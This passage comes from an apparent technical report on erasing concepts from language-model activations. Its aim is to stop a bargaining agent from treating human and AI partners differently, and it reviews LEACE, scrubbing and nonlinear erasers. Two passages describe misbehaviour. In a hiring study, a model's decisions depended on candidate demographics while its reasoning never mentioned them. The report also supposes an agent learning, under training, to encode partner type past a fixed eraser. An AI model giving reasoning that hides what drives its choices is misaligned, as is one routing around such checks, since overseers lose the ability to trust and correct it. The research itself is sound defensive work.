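A second experiment shows nonlinear recovery more clearly. It used photographs of faces, 85 pairs of attributes (such as smiling and high cheekbones) and four vision models. After LEACE, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces, depending on the model, while small MLPs averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. Among faces that shared the other attribute, the attackers kept over 90% of their advantage over chance after LEACE for every model. Pont and Garth also find that low linear leakage over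 a whole dataset does not generally mean low leakage when a separate probe is used for each task class.

These are image vectors, so the sizes don't carry over to a language model, but the method of testing does. A developer who has erased partner type should train separate probes for one-round and repeated games, and for partners who later accept and those who later reject.

Task-conditional LEACE, the paper's own method, removes the difference between the classes within each situation instead of the overall difference. With two situations, it removes at most two directions, and the developer needs situation labels only when fitting it. In the reversing example, it would delete x. In the rejection example, it would equalise the average activations of humans and AIs who respond alike, and still let the agent predict rejections. The overall averages for humans and AIs would stay different,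 because AIs reject more often. Many owners would accept this, since they want equal treatment of partners who behave alike. However, the method is still linear within each situation, so it wouldn't help with the first example, where x is 0 for humans and ±1 for AIs.

### How each part of a layer could use what remains

The MLP is the most obvious way to recover the distinction, since it can compute |x| or |g + x| from a single activation. In Llama models, the MLP also multiplies pairs of intermediate values, so two of its units can together compute the exact product of any two linear functions of the activation, including x² and gx.

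Normalisation can also create a linear difference. Before each sub-layer, Llama-2 divides every entry of the activation by the root mean square of all the entries, and then rescales them. For example, an activation might have two entries, x and a constant 1. If the partner is human, the activation is (0, 1), and the division turns it into (0, 1.41). If the partner is an AI, it is (−1, 1) or (1, 1), and the division leaves it unchanged. The second entry, which was the same for both partners, is now 1.41 for humans and 1 for AIs.

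This effect shrinks as activations get wider. If the other 5,119 entries in Llama-2-13B-Chat also had size 1, changing x from 0 to 1 would rescale them by about 0.01%. Normalisation matters more if human and AI partners produce activations of clearly different overall length. *LEACE* avoids the problem in its experiments on language models by applying the eraser just after normalisation, so the sub-layer receives the edited activation directly.

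Attention computes a weighted average over tokens. If the weights were fixed, this would be linear, and averages that were equal for human and AI partners would stay equal. But the weights come from a softmax over scores, and each score multiplies a linear function of one token's activation by a linear function of another's. When a token attends to itself, the score can contain squares such as x². Suppose a token's score is 2x² for itself and 0 for one other token. Its weight on itself is then 0.5 with a human partner (x² = 0) and 0.88 with an AI (x² = 1). If the token's own value is 1 and the other token's is 0, the output equals this weight, so it differs between human and AI partners.

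Attention is also well suited to using a reversal. If one token holds the kind of game, g, and another holds x, their attention score can be the product gx, which is +1 for AIs and −1 for humans.

These constructions show what the architecture can compute. Only experiments can show whether a particular model has learned to do anything similar, and the answer may differ between layers.

### When the guarantee carries through

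If every computation after the edit is affine, the average activations for human and AI partners stay equal at every later step. An agent that computed its demand as a linear function of the activation would demand the same amount from both on average, although its demands could vary more for one type of partner than for the other. No language model is entirely affine after the edit, because even one without MLPs must turn scores into a choice, which is a nonlinear step.

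Full statistical independence is a much stronger guarantee than linear erasure. If the edited activation has exactly the same distribution for human and AI partners, then anything later layers compute from it alone also has the same distribution for both, even if the computation is nonlinear. This follows from the data-processing inequality, under which processing data can't add information about its source.

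To prevent recovery, partner type must be independent of everything that later layers combine, taken together, and not just of x alone. In the reversing example, x is independent of partner type, but an agent that learns the kind of game from another token can still infer partner type from x.

Even then, independence doesn't guarantee equal treatment in each situation. Suppose partner type is associated with rejection, and the activation predicts rejection but is independent of partner type. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that the activation must then differ between humans and AIs who respond alike. An owner who wants the activation to be equal both overall and among partners who respond alike therefore has to give up its ability to predict rejection.

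LEACE makes the activation fully independent of partner type when having an AI partner adds the same vector d every time and changes nothing else. Removing d then leaves the same distribution for both types, which is why LEACE worked completely in the earlier two-dimensional example.

### Do models mostly use linear features?

*LEACE* defends linear erasure by arguing that linear subspaces describe neural network features well, so erasing a concept may not require nonlinear methods. On this view, nonlinear information about partner type may survive the edit, but the model makes little use of it.

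The paper's results on parts of speech give this some support. Linearly erasing part-of-speech information at the input to every layer raised the loss of LLaMA 13B from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.66. If later layers could easily have used nonlinear traces instead, the loss should have risen much less. But part of the rise may come from damage to other information. SAL, which removes the same linear information less precisely, raised the loss to 3.26.

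We might also expect less leakage from a model whose weights stay fixed. Its later layers learned from unedited activations, where a linear direction for partner type may have been available, so training would have put little pressure on them to recover partner type nonlinearly. The classifiers that recovered gender perfectly from four to eight labels, by contrast, were trained specifically for nonlinear recovery.

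Still, using only linear features is not enough for the defence to work. A unit that reads a single direction and applies a threshold is using a linear feature, and it can still reveal the partner's type. Suppose that after erasure, scores along some direction are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for both types, but a standard deviation of 1 for humans and 0.5 for AIs. An agent that demands 7 whenever the score is above 1 would demand it from 16% of humans and 2% of AIs. Such differences in spread are quite plausible for text cues, since Quaremba and colleagues found that activations for machine-written text are more compressed than those for human text.

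The defence suffices only if partner type acts almost entirely by shifting activations by about the same vector in every situation the agent meets. For label cues, a developer can check this directly by taking pairs of prompts that differ only in the words "a human" and "an AI" and subtracting one activation from the other in each pair. If the difference is nearly the same vector every time, LEACE sends both members of each pair to nearly the same point, which leaves later layers almost no information about partner type at that token. If the difference varies from pair to pair, part of it survives the edit, and the model could still use that part. Such pairs are hard to make for text cues, so the defence is weakest there.

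The model's weights also have to stay fixed. *LEACE* leaves open whether a model trained with an eraser in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) suggests that it can. The paper used LEACE to erase information about image backgrounds at layer 9 of DINOv2, a vision model, while the model's weights were free to change. A newly fitted linear probe scored 0.59 at that layer, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98 and linear probes recovered within two layers. The background information had moved from the averages into the covariances, and training strengthened this nonlinear encoding when the researchers kept updating the eraser. Fine-tuning a bargaining agent with an eraser in place may therefore teach it to encode the human-or-AI distinction nonlinearly.

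## Which layers and tokens must be edited

A model can encode whether its partner is a human or an AI at many tokens and layers at once. Editing only one activation can fail, even without any nonlinear computation, because attention can copy the distinction back from another token's unedited activation.

### How attention copies the label back

An attention sub-layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, all linear functions of the token's activation. The better a token's query matches another token's key, the more of that token's value it receives. When a model generates text, it normally keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

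Suppose a prompt contains a label token, which states whether the partner is a human or an AI, and a last token, where the agent is about to name its demand. The label token's component along the partner-type direction is t, which is −1 for a human and 1 for an AI. The last token's component starts at 0. In each of three layers, attention adds half of the label token's component to the last token's, and the MLP can read the result but doesn't change it. An eraser sets the component to 0 wherever it acts.

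| Edit | What layer 3's MLP reads at the last token | Last token at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5t | 1.5t |
| Last token, after layer 2 | 0.5t | 0.5t |
| Last token, after every layer | 0.5t | 0 |
| All tokens, after layer 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All tokens, after every layer | 0 | 0 |

Editing the last token once removes everything it has collected so far, but layer 3 then copies some of it back. Repeating the edit after every layer leaves none of it at the end. However, each MLP still receives 0.5t before the next edit, and a real MLP could use that to raise the score for demanding 7. Editing both the last token and the label token prevents the copying.

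The eraser also has to edit every token the agent writes. Suppose it edits the whole prompt after layer 2 but not new tokens. A new token still receives 0.5t in layer 1 and another 0.5t in layer 2, because the cached values for those layers predate the edit, and it keeps the total of t through the final layer. Reusing a cache that the model computed without the eraser causes a similar problem. Even if the eraser edits each new token after layer 2, layer 3 adds 0.5t from the old cache.

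No published study seems to have measured whether models recover an erased concept through cached keys and values, or compared last-token with all-token erasure of the same concept, so this argument rests on how transformers work. Metzgar's steering changed Llama-2's style by editing only the final token, but that doesn't show that last-token erasure is enough, because erasure has to block every route to the output and steering needs only one.

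### What the agent reads and writes

Each message from the partner can bring new text cues about whether the partner is human or AI, and the layers below the eraser process these cues as usual. An eraser that acts only on the original prompt does not affect how the model represents cues in later messages.

The agent's own writing can also reintroduce the distinction. An agent that reasons before it decides might write "I'm dealing with a bot here", and these words then become part of its input. A small difference that survives erasure can grow this way. For example, if it leads the agent to write that sentence about 4% of AI partners and 1% of humans, most conversations are unaffected, but the rest now contain a new cue to the partner's label.

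An agent's earlier messages can hint at its partner's type without mentioning the partner. Llama-2 asked more questions when the prompt labelled its partner a human, so a transcript with many of its questions suggests that label. Past demands can also hint at the label in a repeated game. If the agent asked an AI for 7 in the first round and tends to repeat itself, it will ask for 7 again, even if an eraser has since removed every trace of partner type from its activations. Running the eraser from the start of a conversation is therefore much safer than switching it on just before a decision.

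### A concept that returned within one layer

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of a concept returning after LEACE. The model, AION-1, is a 12-layer transformer with about 300 million parameters. It represents each galaxy as 585 tokens, nine for numerical measurements and 576 for image patches. The researchers erased spatial extent, meaning how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small central circle.

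The researchers fitted LEACE on 54,204 galaxies and applied it to every token after the first layer. They trained fresh linear probes at each later stage and tested them on 13,551 other galaxies. As a control, they fitted a second eraser after randomly permuting the spatial-extent labels, so it removed one direction unrelated to spatial extent. The table gives each probe's R². The researchers wanted the model to predict redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance.

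| Property and stage | No edit | LEACE | Permuted-label control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial extent, after layer 1 (the edit) | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| Spatial extent, after layer 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| Spatial extent, end of the model | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 |
| Redshift, after layer 1 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| Redshift, end of the model | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

A single attention sub-layer made spatial extent almost as readable as if there had been no edit. Zhang and colleagues caution that they measured only whether a probe could read the property. The results don't show whether the model recomputed the representation that LEACE had removed or formed a different one.

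The way the eraser was fitted may explain part of the recovery. LEACE was fitted to the average of each galaxy's 585 activations, so its guarantee does not cover individual tokens. If a larger galaxy adds 1 to one token's activation and subtracts 1 from another's, the average doesn't change and LEACE has nothing to remove. But if attention then gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, their weighted sum changes by 0.8. A developer who fitted an eraser to activations averaged over a whole conversation would have the same problem.

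The edit still had an effect at the end of the model, where LEACE had lowered the R² for redshift by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for the control. So whatever representation of spatial extent came back did not fully replace the original.

This evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and AION-1 differs from a typical language model. Its measurement and image tokens exchange information in both directions, whereas a token in a typical language model can draw only on earlier ones. Spatial extent is also spread over hundreds of image patches, which makes it more like a partner's writing style than a label that appears once in a prompt. Erasure of the human-or-AI distinction may therefore hold up better for labels than for style.

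Probe accuracy was again a poor guide to where to edit. Of the twelve attention heads (parallel units within an attention sub-layer) in layer 1, one encoded spatial extent clearly best, with an R² of 0.767. Switching it off lowered redshift prediction accuracy by less than 0.001, and a probe on the other eleven heads still predicted spatial extent with an R² of 0.771. Switching off the head that encoded spatial extent worst lowered redshift prediction accuracy by 0.052.

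Swapping activations was more informative. When the researchers gave each galaxy another galaxy's image, the R² of the redshift predictions fell from 0.931 to −0.13. Restoring only layer 1's original contribution brought R² back to 0.931, and no other layer did this alone. A developer could likewise swap one layer's contribution at a time between "human" and "AI" prompts to find the layers where this changes the agent's demand.

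### Scrubbing every layer

If later layers can rebuild a concept, the obvious response is to erase it at every layer. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing. The developer works upwards through the model:

1. Compute the inputs to the first layer for all the labelled texts, and fit an eraser to them.
2. Edit those inputs and run the first layer on the edited versions.
3. Fit a new eraser to the resulting inputs to the second layer, edit them, run that layer, and continue in this way to the last layer.

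The order in which erasers are fitted matters because each edit changes what later layers receive. Suppose that in the unedited model, the average inputs to layer 2 for human and AI partners differ by (2, 1), with equal noise in every direction. The first eraser removes the first component of this difference, but layer 1's MLP reproduces the second from nonlinear information that the eraser left behind, so the actual difference is (0, 1). An eraser fitted to the unedited model removes the direction (2, 1), which leaves a difference of (−0.4, 0.8). An eraser fitted after the first edit is applied removes the (0, 1) difference completely.

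The LLaMA 13B result on parts of speech comes from the original scrubbing experiments of 2023, which covered two families of language models. The researchers fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and measured the damage on about another 4.2 million, using labels from an automatic tagger. The control removed the same number of random directions at every layer, redrawn for each batch of text. Losses are in bits per byte, and lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

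| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE at every layer | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

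The paper takes this as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. But after scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a predictor that uses only word frequencies. Such a predictor doesn't need to know the part of speech of any word in the context, so scrubbing probably damaged more than part-of-speech information in these models. Scrubbing partner type should do less damage, since it removes one direction per layer rather than 17.

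In the one-layer experiment on BERT, erasure had only a mild effect until layer 8. Either BERT didn't need the information at those early layers, or later layers rebuilt it. A one-layer edit can't distinguish between these explanations. Scrubbing can help because if a layer rebuilds linear information, scrubbing removes it before the next layer can use it.

When the method is adapted from parts of speech to partner type, every token in a conversation gets the same label, so the developer must decide which tokens should share an eraser. Suppose human and AI conversations differ by (4, 0) at the label token and by (0, 1) at each of 99 later tokens. The average difference is (0.04, 0.99), and removing that direction leaves the label token almost unchanged, with a difference of about (3.99, −0.16). Attention can then copy the label from there. Fitting separate erasers for the label, the partner's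 messages and the decision token would avoid this, but each eraser would need enough data of its own.

### What scrubbing still permits

Each eraser in *LEACE* acts on a layer's input, so the layer's attention and MLP both run before the next eraser. If attention turns nonlinear information left by the eraser into a linear difference between human and AI partners, the MLP in the same layer can use it. An extra eraser before each MLP would remove that difference, but not the nonlinear information that the MLP can recover by itself.

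A developer also needs an eraser just before the output layer, because the published procedure fits erasers only to the inputs of layers and so leaves the last layer's output unedited. The erasers in these experiments come after normalisation, which produces a copy of the activation for the sub-layer to read, so they don't change the residual stream. If a middle layer recovers partner type and raises the score for "7", later erasers keep the change out of later sub-layers' inputs, but it stays in the residual stream. Even with the extra eraser, the choices could differ, as in the three-demand example.

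### Repairing an answer or recovering a concept

Language models can also compensate when researchers disable part of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. The researchers replaced one layer's output at the last token with the same layer's output on a different prompt, then measured how each later layer's contribution to the score of the model's original answer changed.

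Disabling an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) can't explain this, because the model was trained without it.

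Compensating for a lost component in this way is different from recovering an erased concept. Suppose an agent asks a human for 5, partly because the partner is human and partly because an even split is fair. After erasure, later layers might give more weight to fairness and restore the score for 5 without any information about the partner. McGrath and colleagues measured the scores of answers and left open whether the missing features also return. The astronomy result is nearly the reverse, since a probe could read the concept again almost perfectly but redshift remained harder to predict.

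In the paper's toy model of self-repair, a component normally passes on a value u, and a later component supplies u if the first stops doing so. This works only if the later component can get u from somewhere else. Likewise, a later layer can restore partner type only if some trace of it survives, for example at an unedited token or in the partner's writing.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, cite later studies that also found self-repair in attention layers, and one that found models resilient to swapping whole layers. They studied undamaged models and found that in five of seven families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means no relation and −1 means exact opposition. The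 pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining.

Patrawala and colleagues also found that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. An eraser that removes part of that contribution may therefore change the next layer's correction too. The pattern is most frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation, and a bargaining agent often names its demand right after a colon. The study compared layers' contributions and didn't erase anything, so it doesn't show that an erased concept comes back. But it suggests that the effect of an edit may look quite different one layer later, so a developer should run fresh probes at several later layers as well as where the eraser acts.

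### Training around a fixed eraser

So far the model's weights have stayed fixed. With further training, the model can learn to encode partner type in a direction that an unchanged eraser does not remove.

Suppose an early layer adds tv to the activation, and training can adjust the direction v. An eraser with matrix P then leaves tPv. If v is the erased direction d, then Pd = 0, so making this component larger has no effect on the agent's decisions. If v points in another direction, part of it remains after erasure. When telling partners apart improves the agent's results, training will tend to strengthen the components that remain. The demand game can create this incentive. In the opening example, the agent earns more by asking AIs for 7 than for 5, so training it to earn more would reward it for encoding the partner's type in directions that the eraser doesn't fully remove.

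Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) make this argument about systems that compress images and speech for transmission in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. They refit LEACE every five epochs (passes through the training data) so that the eraser follows the representation as it changes. One task was to detect smiling in photographs of faces while hiding whether the person was male. Refitting during training kept task accuracy at 0.863, while adding an eraser only after training reduced it to 0.607.

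That comparison shows that a network can adapt to an eraser and stay useful, but it does not measure rerouting, which would require training with a fixed eraser in place. The attribute was also hard to recover even without the privacy terms. A nonlinear attacker identified it with an accuracy of 0.553 both on the full system and with all the privacy terms switched off, while guessing from whether the person was smiling would have given 0.580. Refitting also blocks only linear routes, and in the DINOv2 experiment it strengthened the nonlinear encoding.

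Training doesn't always preserve a concept, though. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained the networks to suppress the output for one feature. When the compressing part stayed fixed, restoring a single constant in the output made the feature detectable again, with an AUC of 0.820. When that part could train too, the same repair gave an AUC of only 0.501, and a linear probe's AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Some information about the feature could still be recovered with more flexible predictors.

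The difference is probably that training rewarded these networks for suppressing the feature, whereas an agent that earns more by recognising AIs is rewarded for keeping the distinction. Fine-tuning on bargaining profits is therefore riskier than fine-tuning on, for example, the format of offers. In either case, the developer should refit the eraser afterwards and test it with new probes, because the old guarantee applied to activations that the model no longer produces.

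## Methods that also remove nonlinear information

Linear erasers equalize only the average activations for human and AI partners. Newer methods also try to match the covariances of the two distributions, or their whole shape. No published study appears to have applied these methods to partner type, so the evidence comes from studies of concepts such as gender, race and toxicity.

### Matching covariances

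*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended the LEACE theorem from linear to polynomial predictors. A quadratic predictor can use squares and products of activation entries as well as the entries themselves. Under a convex loss, it can't beat a constant guess if human and AI activations have the same averages and covariances. For the same to hold for cubic predictors, the averages of triple products such as x³ must match too, and so on for higher degrees.

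QLEACE (quadratic LEACE) applies a different affine map to each class to match the classes' averages and covariances with the smallest mean squared change. For a single entry, it moves both class averages to the overall average, then rescales each class so that its standard deviation equals the weighted average of the two classes' standard deviations.

In the earlier example, an entry is 0 for every human partner and −1 or +1 for AI partners. QLEACE can't edit this entry, because its formula requires variation within each class and no deterministic map can spread out a single value. It can if each value also contains a little Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two types are equally common, QLEACE then multiplies the human values by about 5.5 and the AI values by about 0.55. Both types now have an average of 0 and the same variance, so quadratic predictors fail. But the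 human values form one broad cluster around 0, while the AI values form two tight clusters near −0.55 and +0.55. The rule "AI if the entry's size is between 0.4 and 0.7" is right about 86% of the time, and a small MLP can compute it.

Like oracle LEACE, QLEACE needs the partner's true type whenever the agent runs. If an AI partner in the example poses as human, QLEACE multiplies the partner's value by 5.5.

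Quirke and Belrose tested their erasers by training new image classifiers on edited images. LEACE consistently slowed learning. QLEACE slowed it in simple feedforward networks, but some more sophisticated networks eventually did better on the edited images than on the originals, which they call backfiring. QLEACE edits each class with a different map, which leaves its own mark on the images, and these networks learned to recognise the marks. A bargaining agent could also learn to recognise such marks if its owner trained it further with QLEACE in place.

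The approximate variant, ALF-QLEACE, avoids this by treating every activation alike. It applies LEACE, then repeatedly deletes the direction along which one class's covariance differs most from the average class covariance. In the example, it deletes the entry. This hides the partner's type, but it also hides the partner's formality if the entry measured that. No deterministic edit of that entry alone can avoid this loss. In the noise-free version, the edit turns every human value into the same number, so to hide the partner's type it must turn −1 and +1 into that number too. In real activations, where covariances differ in many directions, ALF-QLEACE leaves some quadratic information in place.

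*MANCE* includes a similar step for language models, in which it deletes the two directions where the class covariances differ most. The tests covered three concepts (gender, safety and sycophancy) in 13 models. After LEACE, nonlinear probes were on average 18.6 percentage points more accurate than guessing the majority class. The covariance step roughly halved this advantage, to 8.9 points.

There is also informal evidence that models use such differences. A reader commenting on a post by the interpretability company d_model describes removing the average difference between two kinds of protein structure from ESM-2, a protein model. A further edit modelled on QLEACE still lowered the likelihood of the correct amino acid by 2%.

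### Matching the whole distribution

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn an orthogonal projection that makes the class distributions as similar as possible. Their method, LEOPARD, takes labelled activations and the number of dimensions to keep. It measures the difference between the classes by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(AI, AI) − 2 × average k(human, AI)

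Here k measures the similarity of two activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a Gaussian k, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the noise-free entry and k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), the three averages are 1, 0.57 and 0.61, so MMD² is about 0.35 even though the class means are equal.

LEOPARD searches for the projection by gradient descent. It works better after LEACE, because matching by MMD alone can leave strong linear signals behind. LEACE's linear guarantee still holds, but a projection of the chosen size is not guaranteed to bring the MMD to zero. A projection also deletes whole directions, so removing a concept that is spread nonlinearly over many of them also removes the other information they hold. On BERT's vectors for biographies, LEOPARD cut a nonlinear gender probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from guessing, but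 kept only 150 of 768 dimensions.

Obliviator replaces the projection with neural networks. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which looks for smooth functions of the activation that correlate with the label. With two classes, HSIC measures much the same thing as MMD. Each round of Obliviator has two steps:

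1. Train an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while raising the HSIC between its output and the original activations. If the developer has labels for a task the agent must still do, such as predicting rejections, the encoder can preserve information about those as well.
2. From nonlinear features of the output, select combinations that are uncorrelated with the concept but strongly related to what the encoder is meant to preserve. These become the input to the next round.

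With suitable kernels (similarity functions like k), an HSIC of exactly zero implies full independence. Training only lowers a sample estimate of HSIC, so it doesn't guarantee full independence. Still, Obliviator brought nonlinear probes close to chance on vectors from BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek and Llama. When the best rival method was applied to unmodified BERT vectors without task labels, the probes stayed 8 to 12 points above chance, depending on the dataset.

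### Following a nonlinear probe in small steps

MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure) edits each activation separately. It trains a nonlinear probe on activations with two-class labels and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change would most affect the probe's output. A step along the gradient could produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes, so MANCE finds the nearest unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary, then keeps only the part of the step along those directions. Each step is at most a tenth of the average distance to these neighbours. The procedure runs for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight rounds.

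The full version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and the covariance step first. The researchers allowed each method to lower accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when erasing gender, by at most three points. MANCE++ met this limit in 37 of 39 combinations of model and concept, and in those 37, nonlinear probes did no better than guessing on average. A version that followed the full gradient met the limit in only 30 and left 9.8 points of leakage, which supports staying near natural activations.

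MANCE has no theoretical guarantee, and the reported figures are probably somewhat too favorable. The evaluation used the same test data to pick each method's best round and to report the results, and the final probe was small and trained only briefly. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether Obliviator met the three-point limit in all 39 combinations or just 13, so it's hard to say how much better MANCE++ is.

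### Giving the label to a decoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, and a decoder rebuilds x from z and the true label c. Training minimises

‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

where λ sets the strength of erasure. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code can leave it out without making reconstruction worse. The HSIC term penalises the code for containing it anyway.

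If reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, the code retains as much information about the activation as any label-independent code can. The proof assumes that the label and some other content, U, together determine the activation, that different combinations give different activations, and that U is independent of the label. It doesn't show that training will achieve either condition.

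The assumption about U fails for the noise-free entry, which has two possible values for AIs and only one for humans. It also fails if AI partners reject low offers more often. The method may then still erase partner type, but lose some of the information in U. Simai and colleagues ran a simulation in which they gradually tied the concept to one part of U. Nonlinear probes stayed at chance throughout, while the code lost more and more of that part and kept the rest.

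They also tested independence directly on tweets, with the writer's dialect as the concept. Tests on samples of 1,000 tweets never detected dependence between code and label, but tests on samples of 5,000 did in 13 of 20 cases on one dataset and 10 of 20 on another. So some information about dialect survives, but detecting it takes a large sample.

### How much useful information survives

The biographies dataset allows a rough comparison. Each row below shows how well nonlinear probes predicted gender and profession from BERT's vectors. Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time. The Obliviator figures are approximate and come from Simai and colleagues, who compared Obliviator with their own method. Saillenfest and Lemberger used different probes, so small differences mean little.

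| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Autoencoder | 54.7% | 72.3% |

The autoencoder lost the least, but 7.7 points is still a substantial loss. The size of the loss depends on the model as well as the method. When Obliviator was applied to DeepSeek's vectors with profession labels, profession accuracy fell only slightly. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off depends partly on how a model mixes two concepts, not just on how they are linked in the world. If so, erasing partner type may do less damage in a more capable agent.

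Akbari and colleagues found that, as with INLP, erasing dialect lowers sentiment accuracy more when the two are correlated in the fitting data. A developer should therefore use fitting data in which human and AI partners accept and reject offers at the same rates. If AIs reject more often in real use, though, activations will still differ overall between the two partner types.

### Putting the edited vector back

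The next layer of a language model needs a vector of the original length, with entries that carry roughly their usual meaning. Most research on nonlinear erasure avoids this requirement by training a new classifier on the edited vectors.

| Method | Needed at run time | Can the next layer read the output? |
|---|---|---|
| QLEACE | the partner's true type | yes |
| ALF-QLEACE | a fixed affine map | yes |
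| LEOPARD | a fixed projection | yes, but with many directions missing |
| Obliviator | encoders and kernel features | not in general |
| MANCE | probes and a store of unedited activations | yes |
| Autoencoder | encoder and decoder | only after decoding |

*MANCE* criticises Obliviator for producing output that may not fit back into the model. Obliviator keeps however many features pass a threshold, so its output may differ in length from its input. Even at the right length, the entries would be new features that the next layer was not trained to use. MANCE's output fits, but its search for neighbours is slow. Fitting took about eight minutes on one GPU, compared with under four seconds for LEACE, and each new activation needs further searches while the agent is running.

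The next layer can't use the autoencoder's code directly because its length differs from the original activation's, but the decoder can restore that length. A developer could encode each activation and then decode it with the label "human". If the code were independent of partner type, the decoded activation would be too, because every partner gets the same label.

Simai and colleagues tried the equivalent for toxicity, decoding every final-layer activation in Qwen2.5-7B as "non-toxic". The model stopped producing usable text, and perplexity (how unlikely the text is under the unedited model) rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the label did similar damage, so the problem was reconstruction error. With a code four times as long, perplexity was 10.9 and the average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.050. This is the closest any of these methods has come to a test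 of erasure on generated text. The text became less toxic, but the experiment did not show that toxic and non-toxic prompts led to the same output.

Most of the paper's results on generated text come from a gentler edit:

h′ = h + β[decoder(z, c′) − decoder(z, c)]

This edit keeps the original activation h and adds the difference between decoding with the target label c′ and with the source label c. At β = 1, toxicity fell to 0.074 and perplexity rose only to 3.81. But this is steering, and the researchers used "toxic" as the source label for every activation, so the same edit for partner type would leave a gap between human and AI activations. Using each partner's true label would avoid that, but the edit would require knowing that label, and any type information in the reconstruction error would remain in h′.

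There is even less evidence about how the other methods affect behaviour. Saillenfest and Lemberger, like Akbari and colleagues, checked whether classifiers trained on edited vectors treated groups more equally. With 250 dimensions kept, LEOPARD reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often their professions were predicted correctly from 0.156 to 0.106. The evidence for MANCE comes only from probes.

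### Independence at one token is not enough

Even if an eraser made one token's activation completely independent of partner type, attention could copy information about partner type back from another token. Simai and colleagues report that later attention to unedited tokens partly undoes edits made at earlier layers, so they edited the final layer. They give no figures for this effect.

A full guarantee would have to cover all the tokens jointly, because they can reveal partner type in combination. For a 500-token conversation in Llama-2-13B-Chat, that means covering 2.56 million numbers at each layer, and none of these methods is designed to do this.

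An edit after the last layer avoids the problem for a single token, because no attention follows it. If the activation there is independent of partner type, so is the next token. In the demand game, the demand is one token, so one edit might be enough, and reconstruction errors would not build up as they could over a long text.

Simai and colleagues ran a one-step test of this kind on Llama-2-7B, replacing each final activation with a version decoded as the other gender. The model then favoured words for the new gender in 99.2% of cases. But newly trained probes still recovered the original gender 63.3% of the time, down from 78.1%, and profession accuracy fell from 56.2% to 49.5%. A bargaining agent edited this way might still make different demands of humans and AIs, and might misjudge its partner's last offer.

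## Testing whether the agent's decisions stop depending on partner type

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the closest full test of whether editing activations makes a model's decisions more equal. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they edited the race and gender directions inside four language models and measured which job candidates the models chose to interview.

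### The hiring study

The models read 111 real IT résumés and answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get an interview. Karvonen and Marks varied only the names and pronouns on each résumé, so any systematic difference in the answers came from the race or gender they suggested. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

In a simple version of the task, the instructions seemed to prevent gaps in interview rates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added realistic details, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. These details included the employer's name and a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The employer's details produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one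 test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's demographics, but its reasoning never mentioned them.

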